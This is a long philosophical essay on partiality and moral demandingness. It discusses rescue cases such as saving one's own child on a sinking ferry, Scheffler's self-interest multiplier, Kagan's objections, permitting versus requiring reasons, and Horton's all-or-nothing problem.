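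These arguments support much of ordinary family life, such as parents getting up at night for their own baby rather than for their neighbours' babies. They give much weaker support for saving your own child on the ferry. An officer should leave a quiet sector if a riot starts in the next one, and you need no special knowledge of the strangers to unlock their door. Your grief would matter, but the strangers' families would grieve as well. Perhaps the damage to you and your family from letting your own child die would outweigh the death of one additional stranger, but it could hardly outweigh the deaths of nine or ninety-nine.

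Peter Railton offered a different defence in 1984. His "sophisticated consequentialist" tries to become a person who favours friends and family, because people who calculate the general good at every step cannot have close relationships. In one of his examples, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, who lives in another city and seems a little depressed. He could have done more good by giving the cost of the trip to charity. Railton allowed that Juan may have acted wrongly, even though he might do less good over his whole life with a character that would have stopped him from going.

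On this view, if you save your daughter rather than two strangers, you probably act wrongly, but from a disposition you were right to have. Richard Arneson sees no paradox in this, and he is correct that it involves no contradiction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations objects that most people are reluctant to think that friendship inevitably leads to wrongdoing, even if nobody is to blame for it. The same is true of parenthood. Railton explains why you should be a loving parent, but he doesn't show that you may save your daughter, which is the conclusion most people wanted.

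### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that a loving person would not ask for such a justification. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, he discussed a man who can save only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. She might hope he would save her simply because she is his wife. If his full reason were both that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, he would have "one thought too many".

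Williams's objection is a problem not only for consequentialists, because the extra thought he objected to is about what is permissible rather than about the general good. Anyone who tells a rescuer to rule out the impermissible options before choosing among the others seems to recommend that same thought.

One reply is that a moral theory is about which acts are right, not what you should be thinking when you do them. Railton's ideal agent acts out of love in the ordinary way. He would try to live differently if he came to think that his life was morally indefensible, but he can jump into the water without first considering whether it is.

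A stronger reply is that we want people's love to have limits. Suppose you could reach your daughter's cabin only by throwing another passenger overboard. A good parent would stop, or at least hesitate. So a good parent must be sensitive to what is permissible, even if they never think about it when they only have to open a door. Susan Wolf has defended a more demanding reading of Williams, on which something is already missing if a husband's love depends on moral approval, even if he sought that approval only in a calm moment years earlier. That may be true of some admirable people, but the other passenger would probably prefer a parent who had thought about what is permissible.

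Williams's example also has one person on each side, so it does not show whether the number of people could ever matter. If a hundred people were shouting behind the other door, a parent who noticed them would not obviously be having one thought too many.

### What the duty rests on

If special obligations are more than a useful arrangement for doing good, there must be some other reason you have them. One possible explanation is that you took them on voluntarily. This works well for promises and adoption. It works badly for a father who never wanted a child, and even worse for what grown-up children owe their parents, since nobody chooses to be born into a family.

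A voluntarist could say that the father undertook the duty by having sex, but then his having caused the child to exist seems to be what matters. David Archard defends a causal view of this kind. He thinks people who bring a child into existence must make sure somebody looks after it, which they can do by finding adoptive parents. But he has to say which causes count. A landlord who rents a flat to a young couple may also have helped bring their child into existence, but he has no duty to raise it.

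Williams's own writings also suggest that our relationships are among the projects that give us a reason to go on living. That would account for why you should not have to let your daughter die for a slightly better overall outcome. But a father who has lost all interest in his daughter still has to save her. Although his projects have changed, she needs him just as much. Even a devoted father would give a strange reason if he said he saved her because she was important to his life.

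A third view bases the duty on the relationship itself. This fits how we talk, since "she's my daughter" sounds like a complete answer to why you saved her. Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake means, in part, seeing it as a source of special reasons. So if you have good reason to value the relationship, you also have good reason to think you have special obligations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Scheffler's argument with the example of a reading group. Your neighbours announce that everyone on the west side of town is a member, including you. The group is good and you might well have reason to value belonging to it, but you do nothing wrong if you stay at home. A defender of Scheffler could reply that being declared a member hardly creates a relationship. Simon Keller and others have raised an objection that is harder to answer. If the relationship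 is what matters, your ultimate reason to save your daughter seems to be that her death would end it, but surely your reason should have more to do with her.

Keller therefore thinks that the reason comes from your daughter herself, because she is valuable and is about to die. This rightly focuses on her, but each stranger is also valuable and about to die. One explanation of the difference is that your relationship *intensifies* a reason that everybody has. Anyone who could open her door would have a reason to, and yours is stronger because you are her parent. Hurka and Shubert assume something close to this in their figures, and it seems the best account of rescues. It works less well for loyalty. You should be loyal to your friends, but friendship can't be intensifying a general reason to be loyal to everybody, because you have no such reason. The account also doesn't explain why being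 her parent makes your reason stronger.

Thomas Douglas, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2019), describes a case that is a problem for several of these views. A couple who plan to have a child, but have not yet conceived, win £10,000 in a lottery. They save it for their future child's education instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. Most people would think this just as permissible as favouring a child they already had. But the couple have made no agreement with the child and have not created it. They do not seem to love it either, because love requires attachment to a particular person and they do not yet know who their child will be.

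Another common justification is that partiality is part of love, and love is one of the best things in life. Douglas thinks this also gives the couple weaker reasons than it gives people who are already parents. He concludes that either the couple have less reason to favour their child than we tend to assume, or philosophers have missed some of the reasons.

None of these explanations does much to justify your choice to the strangers. Scheffler's *distributive objection* is that special obligations give additional benefits to people who already benefit from a relationship. A common reply is that you owe your family more without owing anyone else less. That may be true when you have enough time or money for everybody, but on the ferry the strangers die because you have a daughter to save.

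### Two parents with four children each

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit raised a different problem, which appears when everybody puts their own children first. In a case like one of his, Ann and Ben are strangers with four children each, and all eight children are about to drown. Ann and Ben cannot communicate. Each of them can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both try to help the same family, they will save different children. The table gives the number of survivors in each family:

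| | Ben saves one of his own | Ben saves three of Ann's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann saves one of her own** | Ann's 1, Ben's 1 | Ann's 4, Ben's 0 |
| **Ann saves three of Ben's** | Ann's 0, Ben's 4 | Ann's 3, Ben's 3 |

Whatever Ben does, one more of Ann's children will survive if she saves her own. If her duty to her own children is five times as strong as her duty to Ben's, she must do so, because one of hers counts for more than three of his. The same reasoning applies to Ben. So they both do their duty, and two children survive instead of six, leaving each parent with one child instead of three.

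This case has the same structure as Nair's case of Mary, Sally and their promises, but here the result is worse for the people the duty is supposed to protect. Two act consequentialists would have saved six children. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality is self-defeating in such cases and that we should revise it so that parents should all do what would be better for all of their children.

You could reply that the duty is to look after your children *yourself*, not simply to make sure that they survive. Ann and Ben each fulfil this duty if they save one. But a mother who would rather save one of her children herself than have a stranger save three of them seems to care about the wrong thing.

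Ann has a better reason to hesitate, which is that all four of her children will die if she saves three of Ben's and he saves one of his own. It seems too much to ask her to risk this when she knows nothing about him. If they could talk, they could promise to save each other's children, and each would then have a further duty to do so. Parfit's argument is therefore most convincing when parents can rely on each other, as they often can when they make laws or decide how to fund schools. It is less relevant to the ferry case, where no other parent can save your daughter in return.

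### Third parties and constraints

If a steward with no connection to any of the passengers has the only key, he should save the two strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, this is because the permission to save your own child is personal, in that it depends on what the person choosing would have to sacrifice. You can beg the steward to open your daughter's door, but he would be wrong to agree just because you reached him first.

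An onlooker may also hope that you save the strangers, without thinking you would be wrong to save your daughter. This is much less awkward than hoping that Frank commits a murder, because nobody does anything terrible whichever door you open.

It is more doubtful that a parent may break a constraint for a child. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save at least 100 others. The encyclopedia considers a view on which benefits to yourself can make a difference when you are close to the threshold, and one could say the same about benefits to your child. If your daughter's life counts as five, you could kill someone to save her and 95 others, because her five and the 95 make 100, but not to save 96 strangers. Killing someone to save only her would be far from justified.

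Many believers in constraints think that even this gives personal ties too much influence. They have to explain why your daughter's life can count extra when you decide whom to rescue, but not when you decide whom to kill. Steuwer's account of complaints suggests an answer. The strangers can complain only that you failed to save them, and they can perhaps accept that someone closer to you had a claim on your help. Someone you kill can complain that you killed him for the sake of your relationship with somebody else. As Steuwer said about the waiting list for kidneys, what you owe one person does not usually entitle you to take things from another.

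Some philosophers make an exception for deaths that are only side effects. They think you may turn a trolley away from yourself and towards a bystander, although a third party may not do this for you. If harm to people close to you also counts as harm to you, perhaps you may turn the trolley away from your daughter and towards a bystander. But most of these philosophers think you may not throw someone in front of it to save her.

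Similar questions come up about smaller wrongs. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett describe a man, Carl, who has killed someone and asks his friend Dave to help hide the body. They think friendship does demand this of Dave, but that the demand is not a moral one. Others think a relationship that is itself unjust, such as membership of the Nazi party, can never create a special obligation. That seems right, but it does not cover a decent friend, or a son, who has done one dreadful thing. In that case it is simpler to say that you do have an obligation to protect him, and that you should usually go to the police anyway. In experiments by Lee and Holyoak, people were less willing to report a brother than a stranger, even when they judged the facts of the crime the same way.

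### How people judge someone who helps a stranger

Peter Singer has argued for decades that we should do far more for strangers, but when his mother had Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his principles allowed. He said that perhaps it was harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) begins with this story and asks how people would have judged Singer if he had gone on helping strangers instead.

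The five online studies had a total of 1,399 participants in the United States, after excluding those who failed memory or attention checks. Participants read short stories and rated the person in each one. In one story, John sees someone moving into a flat down the hall and carries in her furniture. In one version she is a stranger, and in another she is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions both women are moving in and he helps only one of them, or he stays at home and plays video games.

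The fifth study had 388 participants. About half of them read everyday stories like this one. The rest read about people whose jobs require impartiality, such as a professor who can meet only one of two students, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. These are the average ratings of how good the person was, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good):

| What the person did | Everyday life | Job requiring impartiality |
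|---|---|---|
| Helped a stranger, with no relative in need | 6.22 | 6.05 |
| Helped a relative, with no stranger in need | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped a stranger instead of a relative | 4.56 | 4.65 |
| Helped a relative instead of a stranger | 5.33 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help a stranger | 3.81 | 3.32 |
| Failed to help a relative | 3.34 | 3.33 |

In stories about everyday life, choosing the stranger over the relative lowered a person's rating by more than three quarters of a point. The first four studies found the same pattern. But when there was no relative to neglect, people who helped a stranger were rated at least as highly as people who helped a relative. They were rated clearly higher in the first two studies but not in the everyday stories of the later three, although the difference appeared when McManus and colleagues combined the results. These findings make sense if people think that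 you owe help to your relatives and that helping a stranger is more generous.

For the jobs requiring impartiality, participants preferred people who chose the stranger, so they did not always favour putting family first. If they thought about the ferry in the same way, they might want a steward to ignore the fact that his cousin was in one of the cabins, though they might judge differently if it were his daughter.

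The study also bears on whether you *must* help a relative or only have more reason to. McManus and colleagues asked participants whether the person had violated or fulfilled an obligation, again on a scale from 1 to 7. In everyday situations, people who helped a relative instead of a stranger got an average of 5.21. Those who helped the stranger instead got 4.00, the middle of the scale, which meant neither. Their average rating for goodness was slightly above the middle. So participants thought less of people who passed over a relative, but on average did not consider them bad or think they had violated an obligation. Participants judged people who neglected a relative and helped nobody much more harshly.

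These judgments were about distant relatives and about chores, with one person on each side. McManus and colleagues chose relatives who were otherwise like strangers so that people would not assume the helper was returning a favour, and they expect stronger effects for closer family. *Re-examining the role of family relationships in structuring perceived helping obligations* (McManus, Mason and Young, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 1,310 participants, the first of which varied how closely the two people were related. A study of the ferry case would also have to vary the number of strangers. If people's judgments follow the pattern of Hurka and Shubert's figures, there should be a range of numbers for which people condemn neither a parent who saves the child nor one who leaves the child to save the strangers.

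## Saving a stranger at the cost of your legs

On the ferry, you could get off safely whichever door you opened, but in the first chapter of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer discusses a rescue that would injure you. A boulder is rolling towards a stranger and will kill them unless you put your legs in its path. You would survive but lose both legs. Most people think you may refuse.

If you could stop the boulder by pressing a button, it would clearly be wrong to refuse. The stranger needs your help just as much in both cases, so your permission to refuse when you would lose your legs must have something to do with that loss. It also matters whose legs they are. Sacrificing your own legs to save the stranger is heroic, but if you could stop the boulder only by shoving an unwilling bystander's legs in front of it, doing so would be wrong, even though the injury would be the same.

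### The demandingness objection

Act consequentialists think you have to give up your legs, because a life is worth more than a pair of legs. For the same reason, you would have to die to save two strangers. You could not spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at a food bank, and going to the food bank would be wrong if you could do more good by delivering medicine abroad. The demandingness objection is that morality cannot require this much of anyone.

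The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands distinguishes the objection that act consequentialism demands too much from the objection that it permits too much, such as killing one patient to save five. Ross's theory forbids the killing but still requires you to give up your legs. An influential example from Bernard Williams raises both objections. George, a chemist, strongly objects to chemical and biological weapons. Others urge him to take a job developing them, because otherwise a keener chemist will take it and the work will go faster. Williams thought it absurd to require George to set his commitments aside. But George presumably thinks that taking the job would be wrong, not just that he may turn it down. The boulder example separates the two objections better, because hardly anyone thinks it would be wrong to give up your legs.

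David Sobel argued in 2007 that the two objections are not really separate. The demandingness objection counts the loss of your legs against a duty to help, but does not count the stranger's death against a permission to refuse. Sobel thought this assumes that what you cause matters more than what you allow. The encyclopedia's reply is that a duty can be demanding even if it only requires you to allow something, because what matters is that the duty applies to you. For example, if you could save your own life only by killing an innocent person, the duty not to kill would require you to let yourself die. This reply seems right, but the stranger may still ask why only your losses should count.

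Some consequentialists reply that you would do wrong by refusing, but that nobody should blame you for it. This still conflicts with what most people think, which is that you would do nothing wrong. Others accept the demand and say that our ordinary beliefs are too lenient. Peter Singer used the example of a child drowning in a pond, whom you must save even if it ruins your clothes, to argue for large donations to charity. But this example cannot show that you must always do the most good. For that, Singer would have to start from a case where you must give up something like both your legs to save the child, and people disagree about whether you must.

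### Counting your own losses ten times

Scheffler tries to say how much you can be morally required to do. He first rejects a protected zone, in which you would have to do the most good half of the time and could do whatever you liked the other half. You would then alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and you could torture people during the free half.

He prefers to let you give your own interests more weight than other people's throughout your life. Kagan found his original wording garbled and restated the idea with a multiplier, *M*, which Scheffler later adopted. Let *L* be what you would lose by doing the better act, and *G* what everyone else would gain overall. You may refuse if

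*G* ≤ *M* × *L*

and you must help if *G* is any larger. If *M* is 1, this is act consequentialism. If *M* is infinite, it is egoism.

Suppose *M* is 10, a life is worth 100 units to anyone, both your legs are worth 20, and avoiding a broken arm is worth 2:

| What you would lose | *L* | 10 × *L* | Saving one stranger (*G* = 100) | Fewest strangers you would have to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unbroken arm | 2 | 20 | must | 1 |
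| Both legs | 20 | 200 | may refuse | 3 |
| Your life | 100 | 1,000 | may refuse | 11 |

The formula gives the expected answer about the boulder, but many people will find it too demanding, because you must give up your legs to save three strangers or your life to save eleven. If you raise *M* to 60, you may keep your life unless more than sixty strangers would die. But then you may also let a stranger die to avoid breaking your arm, since 60 × 2 is more than 100.

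No single multiplier seems to fit both cases, so it is natural to let *M* increase with the size of the loss. The encyclopedia suggests that it might be five when you would get a headache and twenty or thirty when you would lose your legs or your life. Perhaps morality could never require some sacrifices, such as being tortured to death, however many lives were at stake. Scheffler left that question open, and he admitted that the mathematical precision of his formula was artificial. (Whether earlier sacrifices also raise *M* matters mostly for people who could give to charity again and again.)

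### Doing enough good

Another way to make morality less demanding is *satisficing*, which requires you to do enough good rather than the most. Michael Slote defended such a view in 1985. "Enough" could mean that everyone ends up with a reasonably good life, or that you make, say, two thirds of the largest improvement you can.

Suppose one button saves six people and another saves four, and you can press either without any sacrifice. Four is two thirds of six, so the two-thirds rule lets you press the second button and leave two people to die for no reason. If saving them would kill you, the rule might still require you to die for four people, though not for six. It also requires you to lose your legs in the boulder case, because saving the stranger is the only way to make any improvement.

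Satisficing fails because it ignores what you would lose by helping. Jason Rogers (2010) proposed a better version, on which an act that does enough good can still be wrong if you could have done appreciably more without ending up significantly worse off. You therefore have to press the first button. In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar (2019) objects that Rogers still requires you to do the most good whenever nothing you can do is good enough. In a sufficiently terrible situation, you would have to die to save someone whose life would go one unit better than yours. Rogers's view also implies that you act immorally if you tear a muscle at the gym by lifting carelessly in a hurry, but this seems merely stupid.

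Lazar adds that nothing in the theory explains where the threshold for "good enough" should be. One could also ask why there should be a threshold at all, since Rogers's improvements work by mentioning costs to the agent, and Scheffler's formula can do that without a threshold.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

The simplest explanation of why you may refuse, that your reason to keep your legs outweighs your reason to save the stranger, makes it mysterious how you could be permitted to give them up. Kagan raised this problem for Nagel, who thought that personal projects, such as becoming a first-rate pianist, give you reasons that other people do not share and that can outweigh the general good.

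David Heyd had the opposite problem. In his 1982 book *Supererogation*, he argued that reasons to pursue your own ends cannot be compared in strength with reasons to promote human welfare. This explains why you are free to choose in the boulder case. But Kagan pointed out that Heyd then cannot explain why you must save someone when the sacrifice is trivial, because making the sacrifice smaller does not make the reasons comparable.

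Suppose the two reasons do have exact weights, and that your reason to promote your own good is ten times as strong as your reason to promote other people's. If it is a requiring reason, you must act on it whenever it is the stronger of the two. If it is a permitting reason, it can only make it permissible to put yourself first. The results are very different:

| Units others would gain if you gave up one | Requiring reason | Permitting reason |
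|---|---|---|
| 5 | must keep it | may do either |
| 9 | must keep it | may do either |
| 10 | may do either | may do either |
| 11 | must give it up | must give it up |

If both reasons are requiring reasons, you have a free choice only when the ratio is exactly ten to one. At any other ratio, one act is required and the other is wrong. With the figures for the boulder, your reason to keep your legs has a strength of 200 and your reason to save the stranger has a strength of 100, so saving the stranger would be wrong.

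With a permitting reason, you may either save the stranger or keep your legs if the stranger's loss would be between one and ten times as great as yours. You may always do what is impartially best, since nothing requires you to give your own good the extra weight. This matches what most people believe about heroism.

Parfit tried to explain the permission with two requiring reasons by denying that they have exact weights. There would then be a range in which neither is stronger, and you could act on either. The weights may well be inexact, but Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert doubt that the permission depends on this. It would be very surprising if discovering exact weights for a life and a pair of legs meant that you had to keep your legs.

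You also seem to be free to favour other people. If you could either keep ten units of good or give nine to somebody else, giving the nine would be generous, not wrong. Defenders of permitting reasons can allow for this by adding a second permission, to give your own good somewhat less weight than other people's.

But a permitting reason cannot be your only reason to look after yourself. If nobody were in danger, putting your legs in front of a boulder would be extremely foolish, and a mere permission to keep them does not explain why. An impartial duty could count against doing this, since your good is part of the general good. But that duty would make the act immoral, whereas the obvious objection is that you would be ruining your own life for nothing. It seems that you also have an ordinary reason to keep your legs, which makes it harder to say what you should do when the stranger needs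 them.

### What reason you still have to save the stranger

Pummer thinks your requiring reason to save the stranger is as strong as it would be if you only had to press a button. The loss of your legs keeps this reason from making the rescue obligatory, but does not count in favour of refusing. So the rescue is still the favoured option, even though you are permitted to refuse.

This explains why we admire someone who gives up their legs, and why you would have to use a log instead if you noticed one at the last moment. It is less clear why losing your legs would remove your duty to save the stranger but leave your reason to save them exactly as it was. Usually, when something undermines a reason, it does so completely. If you find out that the stranger is a shop dummy, you have neither a duty nor a reason to save it.

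Harman (2015) argues in *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible* that an act can be a mistake without being wrong. In one example, Hannah, a mechanic, repairs a car for Irene, who is escaping domestic abuse with her three children. Irene can afford the repair, but paying for it would mean giving up a night in a motel and driving much longer days. It would be permissible for Hannah to charge her, but Hannah thinks it over and decides that she shouldn't, and Harman thinks she is right. Charging Irene would be a *morally permissible moral mistake*, an act that isn't wrong but that Hannah should not do, all things considered, because of the moral reasons against it.

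One could object that Hannah's two options are on a par, so that she would make no mistake either way. Harman agrees that this sometimes happens, as when you choose between two restaurants you like for different reasons, but she thinks it is rare and that we often confuse parity with not knowing which option is better. She also points out that people commonly ask themselves whether they should do something kind when they know they don't have to. That question would make little sense if moral reasons could settle what to do only by creating a duty.

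This is convincing about Hannah, but it does not follow that refusing to give up your legs would be a mistake. Harman allows that some heroic acts may require too great a sacrifice to be what one should do. If you asked a friend for advice while the boulder was still some way off, "You don't have to, but you should" would sound rather harsh, though it would be good advice to Hannah.

Portmore gives a third answer in *Précis*, a summary of his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*. He assumes that you always have decisive reason, all things considered, to do what morality requires. So if your reasons for keeping your legs are strong enough, morality cannot require you to lose them, even though those reasons are not moral ones. He assesses your options first by your moral reasons alone, and then by all your reasons together. An act is wrong only if some alternative does better on both assessments.

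Saving the stranger does better at the first stage. If keeping your legs does better at the second, neither option beats the other at both, so you may do either. If you only have to press a button to save the stranger, saving them does better at both stages, so it would be wrong to refuse. Portmore uses the same method to explain why you may give your last painkiller to a stranger with a mild headache when your own headache is worse. You have a stronger moral reason to give the pill away, but more reason overall to take it yourself.

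One objection in the encyclopedia is that heroism seems irrational on a two-stage view of this kind. If you have more reason overall to keep your legs, you go against reason by saving the stranger. Portmore tries to avoid this by assessing whole sequences of acts. You may volunteer today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round, because both plans strike a reasonable balance between yourself and others. This works well for volunteering, but the loss of your legs is permanent. Portmore accepts that sacrificing your life for two strangers may be irrational, though many people will find it hard to believe that someone they admire for doing this acted irrationally.

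Lazar questions Portmore's claim that your own interests give you no moral reasons. Suppose you and someone else find some manna, which would give you 100 units of happiness if you had it, or the other person ten if they did. It seems morally best for you to have it, since neither of you has a prior claim. If only the other person's happiness counts at the first stage, Portmore has to say that leaving it for them would be morally better and that you are merely allowed to be selfish. He could add a moral reason to give unclaimed goods to whoever would benefit most. But then taking the manna does better at both stages, so it would be wrong to leave it for the other person out of kindness.

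All three philosophers think the stranger's need still counts even when it no longer makes refusal wrong. They disagree about whether it still prevails over your need for your legs. Pummer's claim that the rescue remains the favoured option is plausible if it means that saving the stranger would be morally better. If it means that you *should* save the stranger, all things considered, Harman's more cautious view seems better, because it lets the answer depend on how much you would lose.

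### Whether prerogatives have a rationale

Saying exactly what a prerogative permits does not show that there is one. Kagan thinks that intuition is not enough to justify a prerogative, and that a justification must also explain why the permission has limits. Scheffler's justification starts from the personal point of view, from which each of us cares about our own projects far more than an impartial observer would. He thinks one reasonable way for a moral theory to take account of this is to free people from always having to do what is impartially best.

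Kagan replies that consequentialists can take account of it too, by counting how painful it is to abandon one's projects. He sees no reason to go further and let people favour themselves. The fact that they usually do so anyway hardly justifies it, and would support egoism as much as a limited prerogative. He mentions two more promising ideas, though he is not sure either would work. One is that people could not be motivated enough to follow an unlimited requirement to do good. The other is that a prerogative makes room for valuable commitments and close relationships.

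Neither idea fits the boulder case very well. Someone with no projects and no friends may also keep their legs, and so may someone brave enough to give them up. Fiona Woollard's justification fits better. She argues that your body would be no more yours than anyone else's if you had to hand it over whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more from it. This also explains why you may not use the bystander's legs, which belong to the bystander. But your coat belongs to you too, and you still have to ruin it to save a drowning child. Ownership therefore can't settle the matter without some comparison of what you would lose and what the other person would gain.

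Garrett Cullity argues that the view without prerogatives contradicts itself. Suppose it is wrong to spend $1,000 on your own pleasure, because you should use it to save people's lives. The people you save will go on to enjoy themselves, which would be wrong for the same reason, and surely you can't have a duty to help people act wrongly. Richard Arneson replies that there is no contradiction, because their pleasure is good even if they act wrongly in pursuing it, and they would get more out of the money than you would.

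Kagan (1991) writes in *Précis of The limits of morality* that his 1989 book attacks both the belief in limits to what we must sacrifice and the belief in constraints. Many people will find it easier to accept a prerogative without a rationale than to accept that they must give up their legs. As McNaughton and Rawling said about constraints, explanations have to stop somewhere, and the duty to do the most good needs a defence as much as its limits do. But Kagan's demand for a rationale is harder to dismiss if the limits permit something terrible.

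### Killing your uncle for $10,000

Scheffler's prerogative depends only on how much you and others would lose, not on whether you would cause a death or merely allow it. Kagan points out that most people think you need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If *M* is large enough to permit you to keep the money, it also seems large enough to permit you to kill your rich uncle to inherit the same amount. Similarly, if you may let a stranger die to keep your legs, you may also push a stranger in front of the boulder to keep your legs.

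This is worse than anything act consequentialism allows. Act consequentialism can require you to kill one person to save five, but it never permits you to kill someone merely to get rich. A theory with prerogatives but no constraints permits both.

Scheffler replied that Kagan had compared only the money. People usually mind losing money more than failing to gain it, and a murderer also risks prison, guilt and the loss of everyone's love. You therefore give up much less by leaving your uncle alone than by saving the stranger. But a murderer who had no conscience and was sure of getting away with it would face few of these risks, and a prerogative that favours psychopaths is little improvement. Scheffler thought that even such a person might not really benefit from killing. He added that it would be disastrous if people generally killed for profit, but admitted that no single murder would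 have all those consequences.

Scheffler also suggested a "no-harm" prerogative, a version of which he had defended in his dissertation. It lets you favour yourself only if you harm no one in doing so, and it permits harm only when that leads to the best available outcome. You may then refuse to pay for the stranger's rescue but may not kill your uncle. He had once given this version up because any reason to forbid harming people for your own benefit seemed to be a reason to forbid harming them for the greater good too, but he later decided that this was a mistake. A rule against harming people is easier to teach and obey than a rule that requires you to prevent harm. If we permit some acts that do less than the most good, this is a reason to exclude harmful ones, but it is not a reason to forbid harm that would do the most good.

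The revised view is consistent and avoids Kagan's example. But like the hybrid view, it still permits the killing in Transplant if that really has the best outcome. It also gives a strange explanation of why killing your uncle is wrong. He could complain that you took his life for money, and telling him that you broke an easily taught rule would not answer that complaint. Steuwer's account makes that complaint central, but it also supports the constraint that Scheffler wanted to avoid.

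### Ninety lives, including yours

Adding a constraint raises a question that came up about your daughter. If losing your legs can outweigh your duty to save a stranger, perhaps a loss to you can also outweigh your duty not to kill. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the threshold for killing is again 100 lives, and you may give your own survival extra weight equal to the rescue of ten strangers. Saving only yourself is nowhere near enough to justify a killing. But if you are one of 90 people who will otherwise die, the extra ten brings the total to 100, and you may kill. Someone who was not in danger would have to let all 90 of you die.

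Many believers in constraints reject this, just as they reject giving extra weight to your daughter's life. The victim loses as much whether or not the killer is among those who benefit. Kagan asked how people who also believe in prerogatives can consistently hold this view. They give your own losses special weight against the duty to save people, so they need to explain why those losses have no special weight against the duty not to kill.

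Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm think your own interests can count against another person's claim in some cases. Suppose someone has thrown a very large man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you vaporize him with a ray gun. He is not to blame for the danger, but many people think you may save yourself. Quong and Kamm deny that you may save yourself by throwing a bystander in front of a trolley, because you would be using them as a means. This distinction fits most people's judgments, but it does not answer Kagan's question. You intend the falling man's death too, so it is not obvious why your survival should count against his claim but not against the bystander's.

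Part of the answer may be that when you refuse to stop the boulder, you keep your own legs, which the stranger needs but has no right to. When you kill someone to save 90 people, you take a life that belongs to someone else, and it is hard to see why your stake in the result should give you any more right to take it. If this is right, the threshold stays at 100 whether or not you are one of the people in danger. The man falling from the cliff remains a difficulty, since his life also belongs to him, even though his fall threatens yours.

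## Saving one child when you could save two at the same cost

There was only one way to help the stranger in the boulder's path, but Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a case with two ways to help. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can stay outside and save neither, hold open a small gap and save one, or hold open a larger gap and save both. Either rescue will crush your arms.

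Most people think you may stay outside, just as you may keep your legs. But if you go in, it seems wrong to save only one child, because you would lose nothing more by saving the other. Horton noticed that these two judgments together seem to lead to terrible advice.

Similar cases are much older. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1979) imagined that he could save either one stranger or five others, that either would require a heroic sacrifice, and that he chose to save the one for no reason. Charles Fried's views seemed to imply that nobody could criticize this choice, since nobody could criticize Parfit for saving no one. Fried nevertheless concedes in their exchange that the choice is "perverse" and "morally deficient".

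Parfit added a third option in 1982, in an example that McMahan quotes in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018). You can save a stranger's right arm at some great cost to yourself, save both of the stranger's arms at the same cost, or do nothing.

### An argument for saving neither child

Suppose you dislike one of the children. You are willing to lose your arms for the other child, but you are not going to save both. Horton's argument about what you should do has a hidden premise, which is the third step here:

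1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. Therefore you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

If this is right, you morally ought to stay outside and let a child die whom you were ready to save, and hardly anyone believes that.

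Horton thought the hidden premise was intuitively correct, and it fits many cases. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) gives an example in which you may say something nice or say nothing, but it would be wrong to say something nasty. So if you are not going to say something nice, you ought to say nothing.

Act consequentialists avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first step, that you may save neither child in order to keep your arms. They think you must save both, and that saving one is the next best option. Anyone who accepts the first step needs another way to avoid the conclusion.

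### Putting weights on the three options

Suppose you have a requiring reason of 100 to save one child, a requiring reason of 200 to save both, and a permitting reason of 250 to keep your arms. An option is wrong if the requiring reason for some alternative is stronger than all the reasons for that option, both requiring and permitting.

| Option | Requiring reason | Permitting reason | Strongest requiring reason for an alternative | Verdict |
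|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 0 | 250 | 200 | may |
| Save one | 100 | 0 | 200 | wrong |
| Save both | 200 | 0 | 100 | may |

Saving neither child is not wrong, because 250 is more than 200. Saving only one is wrong, because 100 is less than 200 and your permission to keep your arms doesn't justify a choice in which you give them up anyway.

If the larger gap were too heavy to hold open, you could save at most one child. The strongest requiring reason would then have a strength of 100, so it would be permissible either to save that child or to stay outside. Saving one child is therefore wrong only when you could save both.

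The figures are invented, but some changes to them give sensible results. With a third child inside, the reason to save all three would have a strength of 300, and you would have to go in. If the only harm to you were a torn coat, the permitting reason might have a strength of 5, and you would have to save both children.

### Why a single ranking gives the wrong answer

If you rank the options by their requiring reasons, saving both comes first, saving one second and saving neither last. The best and the worst options are permissible, but the one in the middle is wrong. Satisficing, which permits every option above some threshold, cannot give this result, because any threshold low enough to permit saving neither also permits saving one.

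You could keep the single ranking by putting saving one child at the bottom. Parfit does this in *Acts and Outcomes* for the case of the stranger's arms. He assumes that acting wrongly is always worse than acting permissibly. So saving one arm is better than doing nothing if those are your only options, but worse than doing nothing if you could have saved both arms. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Chris Tucker's *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality* also defends the view that permissible acts rank above wrong ones. Tucker thinks that if one act is better than another, morality recommends doing the better one instead.

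This is hard to believe in the case of the children. When you cannot save both, it is better to save one than to let both die. It would be odd if this stopped being true merely because you could save both.

A permissible act can be worse than a wrong one, because an act can be permissible when the agent has a justification for doing less than the best, and that justification doesn't make the act better. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, thinks we are tempted to assume otherwise because we imagine right and wrong as regions on a single scale, with every wrong act below every permissible one.

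On his view, you can therefore compare the options two at a time. You may save neither rather than one, and neither rather than both, but you may not save one rather than both. Adding the third option changes none of these comparisons. Once you can save both children, saving only one is wrong because saving both defeats it, not because your reasons to save that child have weakened.

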